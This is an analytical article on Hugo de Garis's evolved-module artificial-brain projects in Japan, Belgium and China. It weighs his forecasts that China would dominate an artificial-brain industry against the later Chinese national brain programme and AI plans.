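# Hugo de Garis's predictions about China's rise in artificial intelligence and brain building

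## What was Hugo de Garis trying to build, and how far did he get?

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired Australian artificial intelligence researcher who spent about two decades trying to build what he called artificial brains. He worked in Japan, Belgium and the United States before moving to China in 2006, where he held posts at Wuhan University and then Xiamen University until he retired in late 2010. While there, he predicted that China would overtake the United States as the century's leading power, and he urged the Chinese government to make artificial brains a national industry. Outside China, he is known mostly for predicting a war later this century between people who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), his name for machines vastly more intelligent than humans, and people who want to prevent it.

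When de Garis forecast a brain industry, he assumed that somebody could build artificial brains. He thought he could do it himself, and by the time he reached China he had been trying for well over ten years.

*The China-Brain Project*, an October 2008 progress report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, describes an artificial brain as a network of small neural networks, called modules. Each module does one simple job, such as recognising a face or lifting a robot's arm. People whom de Garis called brain architects decide which modules to make and how to connect them, and the resulting brain controls a robot. The report likens this to the "society of mind" of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which many unintelligent agents together form an intelligent system. De Garis did not expect such a brain to think like a person. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile written around 2001 by the AI researcher Ben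 Goertzel, who later worked with him at Xiamen, de Garis says that real AI "is still many decades away" because nobody yet knows how the brain works.

### Evolving a module

A neural network consists of simulated nerve cells. Each cell multiplies every incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights and the wiring determine what the network does. Most researchers set the weights with an algorithm that calculates how each one should change to reduce the network's error. De Garis used simulated evolution instead, and called the approach evolutionary engineering.

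De Garis and Korkin (2001) explain the procedure in *An artificial brain*. It starts with a population of strings of 0s and 1s, each of which encodes a complete network. The computer builds each network, runs it on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then deletes the low scorers, copies the high scorers and flips a few bits at random in the copies. Most of these mutations lower the score, but occasionally one raises it, and its descendants replace the rest. After hundreds of rounds, the best network may do the task well, although nobody designed it.

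In a small test of this cycle, de Garis's group at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, tried to evolve a module that outputs a 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) describe the test in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. They ran each candidate on all four combinations of inputs for 64 clock ticks each and gave it a point for every correct output bit, for a maximum score of 256. With a population of only 15, the best candidate reached 240 after about 20 generations. It lost nearly all the missing points because signals took time to cross the module. In a harder test, the group evolved a module that responded to a line moving down a 12 by 12 grid. It produced 35 more 1s for the moving line than for random dots.

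Nobody could say how that detector worked. The ATR report acknowledges this, stating that evolution gives superior engineering but inferior science. De Garis accepted this because he thought that with tens of thousands of modules, few people would care how any one of them worked.

A more awkward limit of the method was that somebody had to write the fitness test, stating in advance what output should follow from what input. That is easy for a line detector, but Goertzel pointed out in his profile that it is not easy for something like dealing with other minds, where there is no single right output. Single modules also had limited capacity. De Garis and Korkin reported one that followed its target curve fairly well for a limited time and then drifted away from it. Their remedy was to use more modules, each covering a slice of time.

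### The billion-neuron brain

In the early 1990s, de Garis ran his simulations on a Macintosh. Each added module slowed the simulation, and the practical limit was about a dozen. In 1992, while visiting George Mason University in Virginia, he first heard of FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reprogram after manufacture. He reasoned that if evolution could run in the circuits themselves, it would run at electronic speed.

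He pursued this at ATR from 1993 to February 2000 as head of its Brain Builder Group. The result was the CAM-Brain Machine, a cabinet with 72 FPGAs. "CAM" stands for "cellular automata machine", because the networks grew in a three-dimensional grid of cells, each of which changed state according to its neighbours. It was much faster than an earlier machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which needed up to 69 minutes to evolve one module, or about 500 days for a brain of 10,000 modules. The new design was supposed to take about a second per module, or under three hours for all 10,000.

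In 1993, de Garis first stated his aim of building an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He still expected to meet that goal on time in the abstract of a 1997 talk at George Mason, *ATR's BILLION NEURON ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*. By December 1998 the ceiling was 40 million neurons. The machine's memory could hold 32,768 modules of at most 1,152 neurons each, or 37.7 million in total, though the ATR report adds that the billion was "still reachable if we really want". The 2001 article gives figures of 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons, 7.5 per cent of the original goal.

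All these numbers describe how much the memory could hold, not how many modules anyone had evolved and connected. Goertzel says the Guinness Book of World Records listed the machine as the world's largest artificial brain, but it was a tool for building one, and the building had hardly begun. De Garis planned for the brain to control a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors, which he called "purely a means to show off the capacities of the artificial brain" in *ATR's ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*. He and Korkin expected the kitten to be running around the laboratory in about two years. They also saw that human labour would become the bottleneck. If an engineer needed half an hour to devise each module's function and fitness test, 64,000 modules would take 32,000 hours, and they expected to need a team of 16.

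De Garis took the work to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, in February 2000. He described how it ended in a 2002 account, which was reposted to a mailing list under the title *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002). Starlab bought a CAM-Brain Machine for half a million dollars. Its first building had inadequate air conditioning, and the power often failed when the machine was switched on. De Garis wrote that the machine worked after a move to better premises, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and the hardware's designer turned it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001 with the dispute unsettled. "In fact I only saw it running for about a month," de Garis wrote, though he added that it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

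This is de Garis's side of a quarrel. He had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and was bitter towards both its chief executive and the designer. But he had no reason to understate what he had achieved. After nearly eight years of work, he had got about a month's use of a fast machine for evolving single modules, and he had not built a brain.

He moved to Utah State University in September 2001 and told KurzweilAI that he would produce a new brain-building machine, with a brain to match, every five years (*AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department*, 2001). A year later he was also working on quantum algorithms, and predicted that quantum computing would make evolutionary methods largely obsolete because it could test every possible network at once. In *MULTI-MOD*, de Garis and Batty (2004) presented software for controlling a brain of 10,000 evolved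 modules from an ordinary PC. That design, which used a PC instead of the half-million-dollar cabinet, is close to what he took to China.

### The China-Brain Project

De Garis had been an adjunct professor at Wuhan since at least 2001, and he moved there in 2006. His first Chinese grant was small. *The "China-brain" project* (2008) announces 3 million RMB (about $436,000) over four years, starting in 2008, to build a brain of some 15,000 modules that would control a robot. The hardware was deliberately cheap. An FPGA board that evolved modules 50 times faster than a PC cost $1,500, the robot $1,000 and the PC $500. De Garis hoped that other groups would copy the approach.

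By October 2008 the plan had grown to 10.5 million RMB, roughly $1.5 million, and between 10,000 and 50,000 modules. Some biographical accounts place the first grant at Wuhan. The abstract that announced it names no university, and de Garis may well have still been at Wuhan when he wrote it. Where the work took place is clearer. The October report puts the project at Xiamen, describes it as about six months old, and mentions "key lab" funding from Fujian, Xiamen's province. The China-Brain Project was therefore a Xiamen project from roughly its first months, whichever university first held the money. (The national brain programme that the Chinese state approved in 2016, also known as the China Brain Project, is a separate undertaking.)

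About 20 people, eight of them professors, worked in teams on vision, the robot, faster hardware, a supercomputer, language and "consciousness". Zhou Changle, dean of Xiamen's School of Information Science and Technology, was responsible for the consciousness team, whose task was still under consideration in October 2008. He liked to call the whole project the "Conscious Robot Project".

The main technical novelty was the module itself. De Garis had always used fully connected networks, in which every neuron links to every other, but these are impractical for camera images. The team's face photographs measured 60 by 60 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each image needed 10,800 input neurons. Fully connecting those neurons would take 10,800 × 10,800 connections, or about 117 million, for a single module that does one small job. So the team wrote "Parcone", for "partially connected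 neural evolutionary" model, which stores a list of each neuron's connections. Evolution then mutates the weights and randomly adds and cuts connections.

A second program, IMSI ("inter module signaling interface"), was to join the modules. It would hold tables of the architects' decisions, for example that the output of module 2849 feeds the second input of module 9361, and use them to pass signals between modules. To see how big a brain they could run, the team gave dummy modules about 1,000 connections each and found that a PC could update tens of thousands of these modules 25 times a second.

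Based on that test, 50,000 modules with 1,000 connections each would hold 50 million connections, less than half of what one fully connected face module would have needed. De Garis and his colleagues estimated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses, the links between neurons. The modules would have one connection for every 20 million of those synapses. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more recent count of 86 billion neurons. De Garis never claimed that his project would match the human brain, and he thought that copying it would take a far larger national workforce.

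The figure based on dummy modules is also hard to reconcile with the vision modules. A module with a thousand connections can read at most 1,000 of the 10,800 pixel values, so each detector would have either ignored more than nine tenths of its picture or been bigger than the dummies. With bigger detectors, the same computers would have run a smaller brain.

The robot at Xiamen was a NAO, a two-legged machine with 25 motors from the French company Aldebaran, which cost about $20,000. The team decided to use the motion software that came with it, Choregraphe, instead of evolving movement. This was quite a concession for de Garis. The first behaviour he ever evolved, around 1990, was walking in a pair of stick legs, and his idea of an artificial brain grew out of that work. The evolved modules would handle recognition and decisions, and Choregraphe would control the robot's movements.

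This matters because the project defined success as making a casual observer feel, by the end of 2011, that the robot "has a brain behind it", the same words de Garis and Korkin had used about the kitten. A casual observer cannot tell an evolved brain from a good library of ready-made movements with a few conventional routines to choose among them.

### The tests

The October report contains two results from pattern recognition. In the first, the team photographed six people five times each, from different angles. To make a detector for one person, they evolved a module using three pictures of that person as positive examples and three pictures each of two other people as negative examples. They then tested the module on the remaining pictures of that person. Its output was strongly positive, and they concluded that it "generalized well".

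Training used three of the five pictures, which left two for testing. Two correct answers on new photographs of the same face, taken for the same experiment, are little more than an encouraging result for a first trial of new code. The test was too small to show whether the module could have picked out its target from a crowd, in different light or a week later. The report also gives no score for the three people whose pictures were not used in training, which would have been the obvious check for false alarms.

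For the second result, the team evolved detectors for shoes, mobile phones and other objects in the same way. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time, and a face detector rejected shoes at about the same rate. De Garis and his colleagues drew the general conclusion that a detector for X rejects what is not X. But shoes and faces look very different, so this was an easy test. The rejection rate also means little without the rate at which the shoe detector accepts shoes, since a detector that rejected everything would reject every face.

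Even taken at face value, 95 per cent accuracy is poor for the brain they had in mind, which was to have thousands of detectors. If each of 1,000 detectors wrongly fires at 5 per cent of the things it should reject, every object the robot looks at sets off about 50 false alarms. These errors do the most harm to the report's most attractive idea. De Garis hoped that when the robot met something new, all its detectors would stay negative, prompting the system to evolve a new detector on the spot. With only 100 detectors, each wrong one time in twenty and independently of the others, all of them would stay negative for about 0.6 per cent of new objects. Real errors would not be independent, and better training would have reduced the error rate. Still, the error rate of each module has to fall steeply as the number of modules rises, and the report does not address this.

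### After October 2008

At the time of that report, the team had not yet connected any modules. They planned to write IMSI in November 2008 and then build a first "micro-brain" of a dozen or so modules. Brains of 10, 20, 50 and 100 modules would follow in the second year, and brains of tens of thousands of modules by the end of 2011. The plan depended on going from 100 modules to 10,000 or more in two years. At the half-hour per module that de Garis had estimated while at ATR, 50,000 modules would have taken 25,000 hours of human thought, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person, not counting time to debug the connections.

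A search of the published record found no finished artificial brain and no figure for how many modules the team ran together. In *Will China Build AGI First?*, Goertzel (2009) describes spending four weeks in China that summer. He organised a summer school at the Xiamen laboratory, arranged for the joint work to be open source, and demonstrated the laboratory's robot to university officials while discussing funds. However, a NAO robot programmed with Choregraphe could give an impressive demonstration without any artificial brain.

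The fullest later description is a book chapter by de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011), also titled *The China Brain Project*. By then, a "Tesla" PC supercomputer with Nvidia processors had replaced the FPGA boards and evolved a module in a few seconds. The chapter describes the design as a hybrid of evolved modules, Choregraphe routines and simple conventional code. Although 2011 was supposed to be the project's last year, the chapter still describes a brain that "will eventually contain" thousands of pattern recognisers.

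De Garis had left by then. He retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to end, and turned to pure mathematics and mathematical physics, on which he recorded lectures for YouTube. In June 2012, Danaylov (2012) introduced an interview with him in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, calling him the former director of the laboratory and writing that he was still working on a book about the project. World Scientific was due to publish that book, *Artificial Brains*, in November 2010, but sixteen years later it is still not out. A Swiss bookseller now lists it for August 2027, and its blurb describes him as still building China's first artificial brain.

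His Xiamen colleagues moved on to other work, some of it related. Xiamen University's page *Dr. Zhou Changle, Professor* lists the former dean's interests as an "imitation brain intelligent system", natural language processing and the computational study of art. Zhou's publications from 2015 include papers on robot dance, a fragment of formal logic and how people's brains respond to Chinese typefaces.

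## What did he predict about China, and why did he move there?

De Garis made his claims about China in three texts, all from his first few years there. The earliest is part of *Multis and Monos*, a book that compares national cultures and argues for a world state. He wrote these pages about a year after he moved, so around 2007, and 赵 (2010), a translation student at Xiamen University, reprinted some of them in *《多元人与单元人》的汉译及翻译技巧评析*. The second is *The Artilect War*, a short paper from about the beginning of 2008 with the same title as his 2005 book. The third is the October 2008 progress report by de Garis and colleagues, which ends with a section on the research policy China should adopt.

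He mixed forecasts with advice, and both with hopes for his own laboratory. The table separates them.

| Written | Claim | Kind | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | "Big China" eventually dwarfs "little America" | Forecast | The "coming decades" |
| Early 2008 | China will overtake the US as "the century's dominant power" | Forecast | None beyond this century |
| Early 2008 | Rival national brain-building institutions will appear, equivalent to the American and European space agencies | Forecast | None |
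| October 2008 | The artificial brain industry will be the world's biggest | Forecast | About 2030 |
| October 2008 | China "should now aim" to dominate that industry | Advice | A 20-year strategy, so about 2028 |
| October 2008 | China should set up CABA, a "Chinese Artificial Brain Administration" | Advice, and a hope | 5 to 10 years, so 2013 to 2018 |
| October 2008 | Other countries will quickly copy China's lead | Forecast, if China goes first | "Soon" |
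| October 2008 | The Xiamen project will win national "key lab" status | Hope for his own project | Three years, so 2011 |

### The world's biggest industry

De Garis reasoned that people would spend heavily on home robots once the robots could look after the children, walk the dog, wash the dishes and teach their owners. Each robot would need an artificial brain. He said the robots must first "become genuinely intelligent and hence useful", which is most of the difficulty. In October 2008 his team had detectors that could usually tell a shoe from a face, and was still testing detectors for motion. The progress report gives no technical reason to think that 22 years would be enough to get from there to a robot that parents would trust with a child.

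De Garis's paper *The Artilect War* partly explains his 2030 date. He expected Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to continue until a single atom could store one bit of information, in about 2020. He thought engineering at that scale would also give neuroscientists new tools for studying how the brain works, and that engineers would quickly build what they learned into machines. He did not think faster hardware would be enough, because he estimated that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate, yet they were "far from being intelligent by human standards". The 2030 date therefore depends on neuroscience explaining intelligence in time, which is much harder to predict than the number of transistors on a chip.

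The progress report also gives different forecasts in different sections. In the policy section, the artificial brain industry is predicted to be the world's biggest by about 2030. In the introduction, the home robot industry "may become" the largest in one sentence and is "probably" the largest by 2030 in another. If the brain is one component of a robot, the home robot forecast is easier to satisfy, because robot sales must be worth more than sales of the brains inside them.

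A looser deadline came out of a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) near Washington, where de Garis was due to speak. Wood (2009), in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*, quotes a Twitter post in which a delegate, James Clement, reported that de Garis saw house robots as the biggest industry "in 20 – 30 yrs". That would extend the date to anywhere between 2029 and 2039, but the post is a second-hand summary, so de Garis's written date is the better one to judge him by.

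### What he urged the government to do

The policy section attributes both the industry forecast and the advice to "the first author", meaning de Garis, so his twelve co-authors may not have shared them. He wanted China to move from catching up with the West to leading it, and he chose artificial brains as the field for doing so.

The strategy covered 20 years. The state would first encourage universities across China to open laboratories for artificial brains and "intelligence science", roughly modeled on the one at Xiamen. Some would then receive "key lab" status, a mark of official backing that both provincial and national governments award. Researchers would form a Chinese National Artificial Brain Association. The last and largest step was CABA, a government administration that de Garis compared to NASA. It would employ thousands of scientists and engineers to build artificial brains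 for Chinese industry.

None of this was government policy in October 2008. De Garis wrote that "plans are afoot" to persuade the education minister and the science and technology minister. He said the most powerful people in Chinese AI supported the effort, but did not name them. He was describing a lobbying campaign at an early stage and did not indicate how the ministers might respond.

He was also lobbying for his own field. The contract for the Xiamen project ended in 2011, and the team wrote in its report that it hoped the robot would impress observers "at least enough for the funding of the research project to be continued". A national strategy would have secured work like his for decades, and the main argument for funding it was that artificial brains would become the world's biggest industry. He therefore had a strong interest in making the forecast sound confident, though that doesn't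 make it wrong.

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis predicted that rival countries would create institutions comparable to NASA, without suggesting which country would be first. By October he was using the comparison to advise China to be first, and he expected most of the leading high-tech nations to follow with brain-building projects of their own. If a country started such a project for reasons unrelated to China's, that would fit his earlier prediction but would not show that the country had copied China.

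### Overtaking the United States

The forecast about national power is a small step in de Garis's argument about a war over artilects, which he expected to kill billions of people late in the century. To make such a war plausible, he had to explain why governments would not stop building artilects when the work began to look dangerous.

He gave two reasons. Once brains and robots were the world's largest industries, too much money would depend on them. The military pressure would be even greater. De Garis wrote that China would overtake the United States "in the time frame we are talking about". He said the United States despised China because it was "still a brutal one party dictatorship", and that the rivalry between them would grow. Neither defence ministry could then let the other get ahead in designing intelligent robot soldiers, so both would end up committed to building ever more intelligent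 machines, whatever their citizens thought.

An arms race of this kind requires only that each side fear the other might get ahead, which can happen while one is still clearly stronger. The forecast of rivalry could therefore come true even if the forecast of Chinese dominance fails.

The date is vague, and de Garis doesn't say how he would measure a "dominant power". The term could mean the largest economy, the strongest armed forces, the most influence over other countries, or all three. He also wrote in the paper that a global government was "likely to exist by mid century". Two rival defence ministries make little sense under a single world government, so if he meant both predictions seriously, the contest between China and the United States belongs mostly to the decades before 2050.

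De Garis also described himself as highly ambivalent about building artilects. Within about a year, he called the Chinese government brutal, warned that the development of household robots into superhuman machines could end in the worst war in history, and urged the same government to dominate the household robot industry. The progress report does not mention the dictatorship or the war. He may have thought that somebody would build the machines anyway, since he considered it human nature to do so, but he did not defend his advice that way.

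### The argument for China

The progress report gives the argument for Chinese leadership in only two sentences: China had been catching up for decades, it had a huge population and its economy was growing three times as fast as the American one. The pages from *Multis and Monos* that 赵 reprinted give a fuller version. China's growth had averaged about 10 per cent a year for several decades. Its population was more than four times that of the United States, and de Garis pointed out that the American population was about five times the British. China might therefore overtake the United States in this century, as the United States had overtaken Britain in the last.

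He also attributed China's growth to its very large population, which he thought contained many ambitious and capable people who set an example to the rest. He pointed to the construction cranes that filled eastern China's cities and to the labourers outside his apartment block, who worked a second job at night. He thought national pride was the most important cause. China had been the world's largest economy until 1850, he wrote, and its people wanted to return to their "natural place" as "Number One".

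This is a reasonable argument about the size of the economy. If one economy is a third the size of another but grows three times as fast, at 10 per cent a year, the two will be the same size in a little under 18 years. But the growth rates have to hold for that long, and countries that grow by catching up usually slow down as they get closer to the leading economies.

The population argument is weaker, and de Garis's own account of history counts against it. He says China fell far behind the West in the century after 1850, when its population was also enormous. India had a comparable population in 2007, and he dealt with India partly by suggesting that much of it was too hot, which explains little. A large population is evidently not enough to produce economic leadership, and pride and energy are hard to measure in advance.

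The biggest gap in the argument is that national growth doesn't guarantee leadership in one particular technology. A fast-growing country can put more money into research, but it can spend that money on many things. Leading is also a different task from catching up, because engineers who are catching up can study machines that already work, and nobody had a working artificial brain for China to study.

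De Garis had a partial answer. His method took a lot of human labour, and he expected that copying the human brain would need large numbers of Chinese "brain workers". If building brains really worked like this, a country with many inexpensive engineers would have a real advantage, and a state agency that employed thousands of them would make sense. The advantage would disappear if another method needed far fewer people, and it would shrink if other countries could copy quickly, as he said they would. He never explained how China would keep its lead once they had.

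In a comment on Wood's post, David Crookes said the project reminded him of Japan's national effort to build thinking computers, which he had read about as a teenager in a book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Japan was then the rising economy, the state backed the project and foreigners expected the Japanese to be the pioneers. "Guess not though," Crookes wrote. One failed case does not show that state-led AI programmes must fail, but it does show that rapid growth, national ambition and public money are not always enough to produce leadership in AI. One might have expected de Garis to discuss this precedent, since he had spent most of the 1990s in a Japanese laboratory.

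### Why he moved

De Garis explained the move in *Multis and Monos*, and much of his explanation concerns what he disliked about the United States. In the pages that 赵 reprinted, he writes that he began to think seriously about moving to China after five years in America, "becoming increasingly frustrated by its many inferiorities". One of the "several main reasons" he gives for leaving is the lack of a national health service, which left some 45 million people without insurance.

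He also complains about guns, the death penalty, inward-looking television and the small, mostly Mormon town in Utah where he worked. He felt "total alienation" there and drove 100 miles to Salt Lake City nearly every weekend to get away. He recalls telling a group of Americans that their country had mostly brought the attacks of 11 September 2001 on itself, and feeling alienated by their shock. He then makes an antisemitic attack on American Jews, accusing them of controlling media outlets and manipulating foreign policy.

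These complaints explain why he wanted to leave America better than why he chose China. He notes that China executed more criminals than the rest of the world combined, so the death penalty can hardly have decided his choice. His stated reasons for choosing China are more personal: he had visited almost every year since 1995 and was fascinated by its culture and long history. He called himself "a bit of a 'cultural adventurer'", and China was the seventh country he had lived in. He weighed its "many cons" for a westerner against its "fabulous potential", then took a professorship at what he described as one of the country's top universities. He tells this in a section headed "The 21st Century is China's", so his forecast about Chinese power seems to have been part of the attraction.

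His career suggests that he also moved because he needed somewhere to continue his research. In the account that Broderick reposted, he described losing his machine and his employer in Brussels. When he joined Utah State University in 2001, he told KurzweilAI that he would keep working on artificial brains for another 20 years, until Moore's law reached its limit. Xiamen eventually gave him a staffed laboratory of 250 square metres, according to the 2011 chapter by de Garis and colleagues.

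His first Chinese grant began in 2008, two years after he arrived, so it cannot have been what brought him to China, although he may well have hoped for such funding. The grant better explains why he stayed.

De Garis seems to have been less occupied with China after he retired in 2010. When Danaylov introduced his June 2012 interview with de Garis, he listed mathematics, physics, the artilect war and a democratic world state among de Garis's interests, and mentioned China only as a place where de Garis had lived and worked. Danaylov did not say there whether de Garis still expected China to dominate the century.

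### Goertzel's four weeks in China

Ben Goertzel, a co-author of the progress report, went to China in the summer of 2009 partly to check what his friend de Garis had been telling him about the country's potential. De Garis had predicted who would dominate an industry that made brains for robots, while Goertzel asked who would be first to build AGI, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In *Will China Build AGI First?*, Goertzel concluded that de Garis was "probably right", at least in the sense that AGI research could advance much faster in China than elsewhere if a moderate number of Chinese and Western researchers took up the opportunity.

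He thought attitudes toward AI were one of China's advantages. American funders had grown wary of the field after "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell because earlier promises had failed. Goertzel wrote that China had never had one, and that its funding bodies treated AI like any other advanced technology. The students he taught had strong mathematics and knew a good deal about neural networks and computer vision, though less about AI based on logic. Researchers worked long hours for low pay, and the economy was still growing during a world recession. The government also wanted to show off its technological strength, and it could quickly direct huge resources to a field once it decided to. But Goertzel wrote that things in China often moved very slowly, and only sometimes much faster than elsewhere.

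But Goertzel also saw several obstacles. Chinese degrees were narrow, whereas AGI draws on neuroscience, psychology and philosophy as well as computing. The computer science graduates he met knew a lot of theory but had little practical programming experience. China had excellent software engineers but no large, cutting-edge software industry, so few people knew how to manage complicated projects whose plans keep changing. In many workplaces, junior staff did not feel free to criticise the ideas of people with higher status. Travel and internet restrictions cut researchers off from colleagues abroad, and the authorities were blocking the service that hosted his blog.

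Goertzel's solution was to recruit foreign AGI experts. He thought they would bring experience of interdisciplinary teaching, flexible project management and less hierarchical laboratories, though he did not think Chinese researchers lacked ideas. Foreigners could also "get away with" disrupting a department in ways that a Chinese colleague could not. More visitors and exchanges would follow and reduce the isolation. But salaries were low by international standards, spouses would struggle to find work, some people would object to the system of government and others would worry about their careers. He made his prediction depend on recruitment, writing that if China failed to take the lead in AGI, it would be because it had failed to attract and keep enough foreign research leaders.

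Goertzel was unusually well placed to compare the two research cultures, but he had spent only four weeks in China, mostly at one friendly laboratory and a summer school that drew fewer students than he had hoped. He was also thinking of moving there, or of spending one semester a year there, and was discussing funding for AGI research with Chinese universities, discussions he found "mildly confusing". He therefore had an obvious reason to conclude that China needed foreign AGI researchers. The obstacles he listed do not depend on that conclusion, and China could in principle have removed most of them without foreign researchers, for instance by building up its own software industry or by sending students abroad and persuading them to return.

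De Garis expected a Chinese lead to contribute to a military contest, but his friend Goertzel was "not really" worried. This was partly because the younger Chinese people he met had an international outlook, and partly because he wanted researchers everywhere to publish their code so that no government would own the first AGI. He accepted that expertise would still gather in China if most of the work happened there, and that any government that seized an AGI for its own purposes would be a threat.

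## Did China build the brain programme and robot industry he called for?

China has no CABA. The latest date de Garis gave for it was 2018, and by then the state had instead chosen a 15-year neuroscience programme, approved in March 2016 and planned to run until 2030. It is also called the China Brain Project, but its aims and structure differ from those of his project.

Chinese planners describe the national brain programme as "one body, two wings". The body is research on how the brain perceives, remembers and decides. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces, which turn the brain's electrical signals into commands for a machine. Home robots are not a main aim. In a Society for Neuroscience *Q&A*, Mu-ming Poo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Neuroscience, said one reason for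 the spending was that brain science is a frontier to which Chinese scientists should contribute, whereas de Garis wanted China to dominate a market.

According to Lu's *China Brain Project*, China's brain programme did not launch until September 2021, after six years of preparation, and its first phase comprised 59 projects with a total budget of about 3.2 billion yuan. That averages 54 million yuan per project, about five times the budget of de Garis's entire China-Brain Project. A *Science* article quoted in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)* gives a larger budget of 5 billion yuan ($746 million) for the five-year plan then in force, or about $150 million a year. NASA, de Garis's model for CABA, spends about $25 billion a year.

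The programme pays for research through grants to existing institutions. CQMU, a medical university in Chongqing, leads nine partners in one of the 2021 projects, on how the brain ages. One partner is Xiamen University, de Garis's former employer, so it takes part in the national brain programme, though this project doesn't involve building robots.

The brain programme still runs on grants. NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Program on "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research"* (2026) summarises a March 2026 call for proposals from the National Natural Science Foundation, the main state funder of individual scientists. Applicants must cover everything listed under a topic, the foundation usually funds one project per topic, and all work must end by December 2030. The state picks the topics, but the scientists still work for their universities and hospitals. An agency like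 NASA, by contrast, employs its own engineers and can make them build parts that fit together. De Garis's method needed that kind of control because tens of thousands of modules had to work as one brain.

The new brain institutes look a little more like what he wanted. Scientific American's *Beijing Launches Pioneering Brain Science Center* reports plans for an institute with 50 researchers and a budget of 400 million yuan a year, to serve as a "docking site" for the national programme. Local governments also spend heavily. In a 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues mention a brain-intelligence park linked to Poo's centre in Shanghai, with a budget of $1.5 billion and a second phase of $2.85 billion. Either sum is larger than the national programme's five-year budget, so that budget is a poor guide to China's total spending, which Hannas and colleagues could not calculate.

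The same study counts 30 institutions that work mainly on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces, with an average founding year of 2013. De Garis had urged the state to start by encouraging laboratories across the country, and something like that happened. But some of the growth did not bring new research. The study's outside expert, the neuroscientist Jennifer Wang, wrote that the more provincial institutes happily took the extra money in 2016 and carried on with the research they were already doing.

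### Who followed whom?

De Garis expected other countries to copy China, but China started later. The United States announced its BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, and the European Union's Human Brain Project began that October. China approved its programme about three years later and took another five to launch it, though Scientific American reports that it had been in planning since the American and European projects began. Hannas and colleagues summarise a 2016 paper by Chinese scientists that surveys brain mapping abroad, partly to justify doing it in China.

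The strongest evidence for a Chinese lead is a brain-mapping pilot that the Chinese Academy of Sciences started in 2012, with 600 million yuan over ten years. Poo and two co-authors wrote that it preceded similar projects in the United States, Europe and Japan. But the American National Institutes of Health had been funding the Human Connectome Project, a large effort to map the brain's connections, since 2010. There is no sign that the United States or the European Union acted in 2013 because of the Chinese pilot.

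His early 2008 forecast of rival national brain-building institutions was more accurate. Within about eight years, three of the world's largest economies had started big brain programmes. The European one aimed to simulate a human brain on supercomputers, which is brain building in a fairly literal sense. But none of the programmes is equivalent to NASA, and the European one ended in 2023.

De Garis had also hoped to persuade Chinese ministers, but the state was already interested in the subject. In February 2006, more than two and a half years before he proposed CABA, the State Council, China's cabinet, put "brain science and cognition" among its top eight topics for basic research. Shanghai Jiao Tong University had run a centre for brain-like computing since 2002.

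The closest thing to a trace of de Garis is a Fujian key laboratory for brain-inspired computing, founded at Xiamen University in 2009 and listed by Hannas and colleagues (2020). Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, name it as one of three institutes outside the main centres whose staff and research directions impressed them. De Garis's group probably helped to establish it, since the province was already giving the group "key lab" money in 2008. That would be a local legacy, but it doesn't show influence on national policy. The body of the 2020 study doesn't mention him, and no known Chinese plan or official statement credits him.

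### Brain-inspired AI in the state's plans

In July 2017, the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which covers AI as a whole. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Its introduction says the plan should "build for China a first-mover advantage" in AI. Hannas and Chang connect this phrase with a scenario from AI safety literature, in which a country uses an early lead in AI to pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The phrase may refer to that scenario, but it is also ordinary business language for the benefits of being early.

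Brain-inspired AI is prominent in the plan. Hannas and Chang count "brain" 27 times and "brain-inspired" about 20 times, though the second count is presumably part of the first, since the Chinese term for "brain-inspired" contains the character for "brain". Stronger evidence is that the subject takes up two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory, one on computers that perceive, learn and remember as brains do, and the other on combining human and machine intelligence. The state was therefore backing brain-inspired AI as one route among several.

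The 2020 study came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Hannas and colleagues examined whether this work was serious. They read state plans and 12 papers by leading Chinese scientists, and they surveyed researchers. They also sorted 352 technical papers by topic to see whether China was working on recognised hard problems, such as learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. They concluded the effort was genuine.

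The study described China's advantages as national commitment, the world's largest supply of laboratory monkeys, looser limits on experiments, fewer privacy concerns about data, and an unrivalled ability to absorb foreign technology. De Garis's argument for China shares only the point about national ambition, and nothing on the study's list resembles the army of "brain workers" he imagined. The study also found no indication that a breakthrough to AGI was imminent.

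The survey team contacted nearly 850 researchers and got 49 complete answers, about half of them from specialists in brain-inspired AI. About 84 per cent expected brain-inspired AI to have more impact than competing approaches over the five years to 2025, but large language models had far more. A group of Shanghai scientists had also predicted in 2016 "major breakthroughs" in brain-inspired AI by 2025.

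In the Chinese review *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) write that current AI is becoming "increasingly less like the nervous system", and that many experts no longer think a machine must think like a human to be intelligent. They want more brain-inspired research and propose eight directions for it, so they had no reason to exaggerate the trend.

In a 2023 follow-up, CSET identified 850 papers that scientists in China had published from 2018 to 2022 on topics that might lead to AGI. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and the work was most concentrated in Beijing. Many Chinese researchers were therefore interested, but the share of Chinese AI research that had this aim can't be estimated from these figures, because the team chose the papers by hand and left out thousands on routine applications.

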